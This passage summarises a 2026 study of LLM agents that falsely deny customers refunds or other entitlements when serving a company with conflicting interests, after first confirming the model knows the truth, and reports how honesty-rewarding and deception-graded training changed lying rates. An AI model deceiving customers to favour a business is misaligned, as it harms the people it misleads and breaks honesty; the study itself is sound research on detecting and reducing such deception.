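*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies a related problem but isn't a replication. It places a model between a customer and a company whose interests conflict, such as when the customer is entitled to a refund that the company would rather not pay. Before each conversation, it asks the model a neutral question to check that the model knows what the customer is owed, so ignorance can't explain a false denial. Some of the 18 models tested rarely made false claims when they had only a business incentive to do so, while others made them in several of the eight customer-service domains.

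The same work then used the benchmark for training. Rewarding honesty lowered the rate of deception, but none of the rewards that favored the company raised it beyond noise. This is weaker evidence for El and Zou's worry than their own results, but they counted invented details in persuasive writing, while this experiment counted false statements by a model that had just shown it knew the truth. Training that graded the deception itself didn't make lies more frequent under the business incentive either, but it did make lies more likely to succeed in control conversations, where the model had no such incentive.
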